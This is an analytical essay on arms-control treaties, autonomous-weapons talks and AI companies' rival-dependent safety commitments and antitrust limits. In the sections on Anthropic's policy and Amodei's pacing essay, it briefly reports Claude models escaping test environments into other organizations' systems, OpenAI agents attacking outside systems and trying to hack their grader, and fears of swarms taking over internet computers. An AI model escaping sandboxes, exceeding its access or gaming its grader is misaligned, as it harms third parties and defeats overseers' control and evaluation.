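An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close, sometimes decades after the war has ended. Governments first tried to control these mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty of 1980 on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. In May 1996 they agreed on tighter restrictions, which neither banned the mines nor limited how many an army could lay. Mines had to be detectable, and those laid outside fenced and guarded areas had to destroy or deactivate themselves.

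In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to come back to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban. At the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could settle any dispute. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, among other changes. The other governments refused, and 122 countries signed the treaty that December without the United States.

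Members of the Ottawa treaty promise never to use, develop, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or help anyone else to do so. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years to clear mined land, though they can ask to extend the clearance deadline. The treaty needed ratification by any 40 countries to take effect, and it did so in March 1999. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

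The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas have never joined the landmine ban. The United States, Russia, China and India did accept the weaker 1996 rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The main military powers are therefore bound only by the looser of the two landmine agreements.

### How non-parties behaved

The best record of what happened next is *Landmine Monitor*, an annual survey published by campaigners for the ban:

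| | Around 1999 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Countries making mines | More than 50 had done so | 12 listed as producers in 2024 |
| Governments laying mines | About a dozen | One in 2018–2021 (Myanmar), four in 2024 |
| Non-parties' stockpiles | About 160 million | Under 50 million |
| Recorded casualties per year | About 9,200 | About 3,500 in 2013, 6,279 in 2024 |

Trade provides the best evidence that the ban affected countries that did not join. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States adopted formal limits on exports, and for two decades the survey found only small, unacknowledged transfers. The Ottawa treaty probably helped by removing most of the customers. But the United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so some of the credit belongs to the public campaign that produced it.

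The fall in stockpiles is weaker evidence. The survey once estimated that China had 110 million mines, and in 2014 China put the number below 5 million. Most of the apparent reduction could therefore be a correction to a bad estimate.

Production fell mainly because producers joined the treaty, though Egypt and Israel stopped producing mines without joining. The casualty figures are also hard to interpret, because they include casualties from other unexploded weapons and homemade mines. Armed groups lay many of the homemade mines, and only states can join the treaty. Geneva Call, a Swiss organization, has persuaded about 50 such groups to sign a parallel pledge. Casualties rose again after 2013 with the wars in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere. Myanmar, a non-party, had the most casualties in 2024, about 2,000.

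Voluntary restraint by non-parties was also easy to reverse. President Barack Obama limited American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014. President Donald Trump dropped the limit in 2020, and President Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In November 2024 Biden agreed to send the mines to Ukraine, which had promised not to acquire any as a member of the treaty.

### Five members leave

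In March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa treaty. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Two weeks later Finland, which has a 1,340-kilometer border with Russia, announced that it also planned to leave.

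| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because the treaty delays withdrawal for a member at war. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no suspension clause, and several members objected. Ukraine's best legal argument is that the Vienna Convention sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. But the drafters did foresee war, which is why they included the delay.

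Russia's refusal to join cannot by itself explain the withdrawals, because Russia was already outside the treaty, with an estimated 26 million mines, when all five countries joined. Their situation changed in 2022, when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made an attack on Russia's other neighbors seem more likely. The war also suggested that mines were more useful than many officers had thought, since Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023.

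Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty. Its decision suggests that each government was judging how much it needed mines for its own defense, rather than simply reacting to an outsider's use of a banned weapon. A Russian signature probably would not have reassured anyone, since Russia had invaded Ukraine despite promising to respect its borders.

Defenders of the Ottawa treaty reply that it was meant for wartime, and that a ban members drop when they feel threatened protects nobody. They also question the military case for mines. A 1990s study of 26 conflicts, commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), found that anti-personnel mines had rarely, if ever, decided the outcome. The treaty already allows anti-vehicle mines and explosives that a soldier sets off by remote control. If Finland or Poland lays mines on its own soil, its own farmers and children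 may step on them. The defenders also fear that states will leave other treaties. Lithuania had already left the ban on cluster munitions in March 2025.

These replies are strongest on the harm to civilians. The Red Cross study of landmines' military value predates the war in Ukraine, and governments facing Russia may reasonably give more weight to recent experience.

The Ottawa treaty had no equivalent of the 1936 naval treaty's escalator clause, so a member that wanted even a few mines had to leave altogether. Such a clause might have kept Finland in. But it would also have treated mines as acceptable against a dangerous enough enemy, and much of the treaty's influence on outsiders came from making no such exception.

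The CCW's 1996 rules still bind the five countries. Most other governments continue to support the ban. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 159 to 1, with 19 abstentions, for a resolution promoting it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Russia cast the only vote against.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

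An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a soldier might launch a drone towards an area and let its software decide which vehicles to hit. Campaigners told the Associated Press that armed forces have already used such drones in a few places but not yet widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

CCW members have discussed these weapons since 2014, and in 2016 they established a formal group of government experts, which has worked on them since. All 128 members have a vote, and in practice each has a veto. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, notes that this lets individual great powers block decisions.

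States argued for years even over what to call the weapons. Most wanted to remove the word "lethal" from the working description, but China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The word matters because rules limited to lethal weapons might not cover a system designed to destroy equipment or injure people.

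The UN General Assembly can act by majority, and since 2023 it has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

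In October 2026, 163 states supported a new UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that campaign for a treaty.

Individual countries' votes are more informative than the totals. The United States supported the first two resolutions and opposed the third. India voted against the first, abstained on the second, and was not listed among the opponents or abstainers in December 2025. China abstained each time. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine among those that abstained in 2024. Within months, all of these except Ukraine were preparing to leave the mine ban, so doubts about new weapons limits extended beyond the great powers.

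These votes are not binding, and they overstate support for a treaty. The 2025 resolution asked CCW members to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", but it did not start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls this a modest approach and criticizes the text for dropping the previous year's provision for talks open to every country. The majority in the General Assembly had therefore sent the question back to the CCW, where one country can block it.

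### The review conference of November 2026

The experts finished their report in early September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that obeying international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with that law. The organization also says that Russia and the United States were among the countries that weakened the text. By then 76 states wanted to begin negotiations, including 70 CCW members, about 55% of the CCW's membership.

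Two months later the members held a review conference in Geneva. At the start, Russia objected to the European Union's speaking rights, and the meeting never formally adopted an agenda, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official interviewed in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). The delegates spent the whole week in informal sessions.

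Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war already covered the technology. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* in The Jerusalem Post.

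Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account is a partisan one, but it follows the wording closely:

| Stage | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
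| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The delegates accepted the last version on November 21. The experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and the members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

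Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. An unnamed diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "at least" remained possible. That is fair, but any member can still veto a protocol in 2028, and the supporters kept the possibility open by giving up nearly everything they had asked for.

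Each CCW protocol binds only the members that separately accept it, so Russia and the United States could have let the others write one and then declined to join, instead of blocking the talks. They may have expected a protocol to affect them anyway. Allies might refuse to take part in operations that used banned weapons, and the rule could eventually become customary law. Unlike most of the earlier holdouts, these likely non-parties take part in the negotiations and can prevent an agreement.

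### A treaty without the military powers

Supporters could leave the CCW and write their own treaty, as Canada and its partners did in 1997. Rauf told Deen that the most committed states are increasingly ready to do this. Their decision depends on what the experts produce by 2028 and how many governments are willing to leave.

A separate treaty could contain real prohibitions, since its opponents would have no veto over the wording. The Ottawa treaty gives some reason to expect that it would also affect countries that don't join. If a hundred countries refused to buy weapons that choose human targets, manufacturers would have fewer customers for them. Members that fight alongside the United States would have to work out which of its systems they could lawfully assist. The treaty would also apply to smaller armies that might otherwise acquire these weapons within a few years. Each country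 that joined would add to these benefits, even if the great powers stayed out.

One argument against such a treaty is that major military powers would not join. Amnesty International, cited in KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, says the United States, Russia, China and India all prefer national guidelines or existing law to a binding global framework. Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything*, a company newsletter, argues that a treaty without those four and Israel "regulates practically nothing", because those five countries make most of the weapons. That is an overstatement, since Turkey, South Korea and several European countries also have advanced drone industries, but the treaty would still not cover the largest programs.

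Autonomous weapons would also be harder to give up than landmines, which makes the Ottawa precedent less encouraging. Many armies could give up anti-personnel mines without losing much military strength, yet five countries reversed that decision when they felt threatened. Drones are far more important. Deen quotes the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that they cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. Human operators still fly most of these drones, but jamming can cut the radio link, and a drone that finds its own target does not need that link. A country expecting to fight Russia would have good reason to want such drones.

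Compliance would be harder to check, too. A deminer can dig up a mine and identify who made it, but two drones may differ only in their software, and an army could switch from human control to autonomous attack with an update. After a strike, investigators might not be able to tell which mode the drone was in. A member that suspected its neighbor of cheating would struggle to prove it, just as Britain and the United States struggled to prove the size of Japan's battleships.

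The CCW's defenders can also point to its 1996 mine rules, which the United States, Russia, China and India accepted because they had helped write them. Consensus can produce weak rules that bind the countries that matter most. But investigators have documented Russia's use of booby traps and mines in civilian areas of Ukraine, which suggests that accepting the rules did little to restrain it.

A separate treaty would therefore do more to limit the spread of autonomous weapons than to restrain the countries already developing them. If its supporters wait until 2028, they lose two years, during which more armies may come to depend on these weapons. Waiting makes sense only if Russia and the United States might change their positions, and so far each has either moved further from supporting a treaty or kept the same position.

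### Declarations on military AI

Some governments have tried promises that are not legally binding, which should be easier for rival countries to accept. These promises cover military AI in general, including software that analyzes intelligence or recommends targets.

In February 2023 the Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. More than 60 countries endorsed its call to action, including the United States and China. At the same summit the United States introduced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it say they will follow international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test their systems, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. An early draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear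 weapons, but the final version left this out. By late 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed the US declaration, most of them American allies and partners, but China, Russia and India had not.

The later summits attracted less support from the countries that mattered most:

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
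| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that the text for the 2026 summit was meant to turn ideas from the first two summits into practical steps. According to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*, Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed it, but the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, did not.

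The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, explained the refusals as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which countries support responsible AI in theory but fear a disadvantage if their adversaries ignore the rules, BTW Media reports. This would be a good explanation for refusing a binding limit, but it is less convincing for a declaration that restricts nobody, since a signatory that was falling behind could change its policy. Ukraine signed even though it has more reason than most to fear a disadvantage.

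A change of government explains more of the United States' position. In 2024 it voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI, and in 2025 it voted against a similar one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US objection that the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The 2025 resolution authorized a three-day meeting to exchange views and set no limits that could have put the United States behind China, which neither opposed it nor abstained.

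The nuclear powers were also divided in December 2025, when the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, although the American, British and French governments had said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

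## AI company pledges that depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful AI models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 because it did not want to stop while its rivals continued. OpenAI had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Both companies have written clauses into their safety policies that depend on what competitors do, as the naval powers did in their 1936 treaty.

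### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level specified the safeguards a model needed, based on what it could do. Anthropic pledged to pause training or delay release if it became able to build models at the next level before the safeguards for them were ready.

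The promise did not depend on what other companies did, except in an extreme emergency. For example, if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. The October 2024 version widened this exception. If any other developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

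Anthropic loosened some of the requirements too. In May 2025, it stopped requiring its third level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied that level to a new model. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that few employees would be able to steal a model.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the company's promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic said the change responded to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely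 enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not steal it and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log and analyze all critical development work, test its models' behavior and publish the findings. It says it can't guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

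Critics called this a broken promise. The 2023 policy was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when stopping would hurt the company, and losing ground to competitors was the most predictable harm. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic announced the change openly rather than secretly breaching the old policy. But rivals had little reason to rely on a pause that Anthropic could cancel by revising its own policy. By July 2026, it had revised the policy eight times.

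Kaplan's argument is strongest for a single uncontrollable system, where one careless developer can undo everyone else's caution. It is weaker for ordinary accidents, because a company that pauses still prevents its own accidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization.

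Anthropic's chief executive also believes that one company's example can change the others. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If a pause had the same effect, a unilateral promise would be more valuable than Kaplan suggests. But the recruits a practice attracts may make up for its expense, while a company that pauses for a long time could lose its customers.

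### When Anthropic promises to wait

The appendix "Commitments Related to Competitors" contains what remains of the promise to delay. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress, plausibly because of automation, becomes twice as fast as both the rate expected otherwise and the best sustained rate before AI contributed much.

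Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If companies used to gain a factor of 3 each year from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better algorithms, they improved by a factor of 9 a year, and at double the rate they would improve by a factor of 81 a year. The July revision clarified that overall progress has to speed up, so if AI tools doubled the pace of research but a chip shortage cut it back to the old rate, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed on this test.

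The appendix covers three situations:

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs overall |
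| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic has to wait only as long as its lead lasts. If it is nine months ahead but needs a year to make its model safe, the commitment ends when a rival catches up after nine months, and Anthropic may go ahead with the safety work unfinished.

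The commitment to match careful competitors has a different weakness: it applies only if all of them are careful. Suppose four rivals have highly capable models, and three can show that the risk is contained but the fourth can't. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it is not in the lead and not every competitor has strong measures. It would still have to try to copy better safeguards where practical. One careless company can therefore release Anthropic from its strongest commitments when a delay might matter most.

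Anthropic partly addressed this in April 2026 by adding that it might pause in other circumstances too. It now says it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to the company.

Anthropic does have to explain its decisions in a report on its models' risks, which it publishes every three to six months. If it thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk and justifies going ahead partly because others would create the risk anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major role, the report needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to protect its public mission. If the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the missing parts and publish an assessment.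 These rules don't require a delay, but they make it harder for executives to use rivals as an excuse unnoticed.

### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

OpenAI's clause appears in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards for models with dangerous abilities in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements on four conditions:

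- It rigorously confirms that the risks have actually changed.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced an adjustment under this clause, though later revisions of the framework may have changed the terms.

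The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose a rival's release raises the yearly chance of a serious biological attack from 1% to 5%. OpenAI calculates that weakening the filters on its own model would add only 0.2 percentage points, because attackers can already use the rival's model, and it might reasonably say that this is not a meaningful increase. But if ten companies each weakened their filters for the same reason, together they could add 2 points, half the increase caused by the rival's release.

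| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No promise to delay | Required safeguards apply |
| Trigger | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close competitors are careful | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Proof | "Clear" or "strong" evidence before a promise to delay applies | Rigorous confirmation before safeguards can fall |
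| Publicity | Regular risk reports, which must explain any reliance on rivals' conduct | Public acknowledgment of the adjustment |
| Floor | Competitors' level, if all of them are careful; otherwise Anthropic's own plans | Above the careless rival's level, with no meaningful increase in overall risk |

Under these clauses, not knowing what a rival is doing weakens Anthropic's commitments but not OpenAI's. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors does not apply if it cannot show that the rival is careful. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place unless it can confirm that the rival is careless. In 1938, Britain and the United States had no proof of what Japan was building, and they treated its refusal to answer as grounds to escalate. OpenAI's wording should prevent it from treating a rival's silence that way, as long as it takes the word "rigorously" seriously.

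OpenAI's clause also puts the burden of justification on the company that wants to relax its commitments, which makes it the better design in principle. But OpenAI's minimum falls along with the rival's standards, and in both cases the company decides for itself whether the facts meet the test. Google DeepMind kept even more discretion in its February 2025 framework, where it said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

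### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attacks were unrelated to the agents' task, and the agents also tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the entire internet.

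He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behavior from the weak models of the time. Current models, however, misbehave in ways researchers can study. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could therefore greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it making models safer.

Amodei proposed three steps, and said that companies and governments need not take them strictly in order:

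- Each leading company gives independent evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

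Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps depend on rivals or foreign governments.

Evaluators could also make Anthropic's competitor clause more useful. The company promises to match careful rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are careful, which it can't easily get from outside. An evaluator working inside each company could provide that evidence, much as government supervisors work alongside the staff at some banks. But a rival that refuses to admit evaluators remains as hard to judge as before, and that uncertainty could still release Anthropic from its promise.

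OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to ABC News. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also said AI development needed to slow down. Neither statement committed a company to a slower schedule.

One objection is that these companies could have slowed down without asking anyone. Amodei answers that coordination lets them gain time without losing their commercial position or the US lead. This is a reasonable account of the incentives, but it also means that his company won't hold back if doing so would bring serious losses. Investors had a lot at stake. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".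 OpenAI put off its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia.

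The text, which takes up one page without the signatures, calls for four layers of control at companies that train and release frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
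- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The outside auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluator, but a company could satisfy the accord with an occasional audit, without giving the auditor a badge and a laptop. Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

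Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The same day, as Basu notes, The New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before its models attacked other organizations, and that executives had dismissed those concerns. If that report is right, a second internal team would have helped little unless executives listened to it. The auditor and the board committee are therefore more valuable additions, though the company still chooses how to respond to them.

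Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, both develop their own models and rent computing power to other AI companies. They lose nothing by staying out, because the accord has no trade ban, deposit or other penalty for outsiders, and signatories get no benefit that they could withhold from non-signatories. The accord also does not need a competitor clause, because a signatory that wants to leave can stop complying.

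Public promises can still have some legal force. US law prohibits deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission could sue a company that falsely told customers it had undergone an independent audit. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But Anthropic addresses that law in a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so departing from the policy would not automatically break the law.

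### From voluntary steps to a law

In his second essay, in November, Amodei asked Congress to go further and pass legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing frontier AI development more generally. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and it voluntarily took several other steps toward the proposed rules.

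One of these steps was a 14-day waiting period, whereas Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the law. The difference gives a rough idea of how much delay Anthropic thinks it can accept alone. It loses two weeks if it waits 14 days and its rivals don't wait. If a law makes every US company wait 90 days, Anthropic loses no ground to its domestic rivals, though all US companies lose ground to foreign developers. In Barrett's terms, the law prevents domestic companies from making the choice that is best for an outsider.

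*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Part of the suspicion is that the company is asking Congress to impose Anthropic's own rules on everybody else. Its voluntary steps weaken this complaint a little, because it accepted some of the burden first, but they don't show that a small competitor could bear the same burden.

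### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

US antitrust law makes it difficult for the leading AI companies to slow down through a contract that a court would enforce, even if they all want to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

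Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic agree that neither will release a stronger model before next June. Customers have to use older models for longer, and neither company needs to cut prices to keep up with the other. A judge could treat the agreement as a limit on output and refuse to consider the companies' reasons for it. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and each company can be liable for the whole amount. If the delay cost customers $2 billion, either company could owe $6 billion.

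A court might reject a safety argument even if it agreed to consider it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had barred its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow companies to defend a restraint by arguing that competition is harmful. If competition is too dangerous in some industry, Congress has to make the exception. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

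Agreements about research can also break the law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main US carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. AI companies that agreed to cap their training runs would also be promising not to outdo one another in research, although the carmakers' motives looked much worse than Amodei's because they were holding back a technology that protected the public.

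European law is more open to this kind of argument, because it can permit an agreement whose benefits to consumers outweigh the harm to competition. In 1999 the European Commission allowed manufacturers to agree to stop selling their least efficient washing machines, partly because of the environmental benefits. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

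Much safety cooperation is still possible in the United States:

| What companies might do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Decide independently to slow down | Very low, because there is no agreement |
| Share information about attacks and safety failures | Low, if they leave out prices and release plans |
| Develop common tests that anyone can use | Usually low, if each company decides what to do with the results |
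| Lobby together for a law | Very low, because the law protects petitioning the government |
| Agree on release dates or limits on training | High |
| Agree to cut off companies that refuse the limits | High |

US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and reports of unwanted model behavior are similar. Shared tests carry more antitrust risk if the largest companies write them to keep out small companies.

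Companies can also form an illegal agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which asked them to set minimum ticket prices and showed each that the others had received it. They largely complied, and the Supreme Court allowed the judge to infer a conspiracy. A plaintiff might compare this letter to an essay in which one chief executive asks all the others to slow down. The comparison is weak as long as each company has its own reasons for caution, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked other companies. It would be stronger if rivals began announcing matching delays.

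Anthropic's competitor clause seems fairly safe by this standard. Anthropic promises to match rivals' safety measures, not their prices or release dates, and asks for nothing in return. A clause that promised a six-month delay if OpenAI promised the same would be riskier, even though it would do more to solve the collective action problem.

### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI can give evaluators access to its models, share incident reports or delay its own models under existing law. It would need more legal protection to agree with Anthropic and Google on how fast all three may develop AI.

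The White House Accord does not protect companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their joint effort to raise prices. The Supreme Court held that official encouragement did not make the effort legal without an exemption from Congress. Companies that meet under the accord to write safety standards are probably acting legally, but they could not defend a secret agreement on release dates by citing Trump's signature.

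The government can help in some ways without a new law. The Justice Department can review a proposed arrangement and tell the companies whether it intends to sue, though this does not stop customers from suing. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act goes further by letting the president sponsor voluntary agreements that serve national defense and giving participants a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The act fits a slowdown in AI development less well, because it is mainly about getting companies to produce more.

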